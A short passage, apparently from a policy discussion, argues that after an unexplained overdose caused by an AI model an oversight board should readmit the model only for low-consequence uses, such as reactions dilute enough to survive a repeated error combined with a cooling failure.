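Sometimes nobody finds the cause of an incident. Permanently banning a model that suggests pigment mixtures would then be excessive. After an unexplained overdose, however, the board has no reason to think the error won't recur, so it should allow the model back only for uses in which the same error could do no serious harm. For Proposal B, this could mean reactions so dilute that the vessel would survive even if the model repeated its mistake and the cooling failed at the same time.
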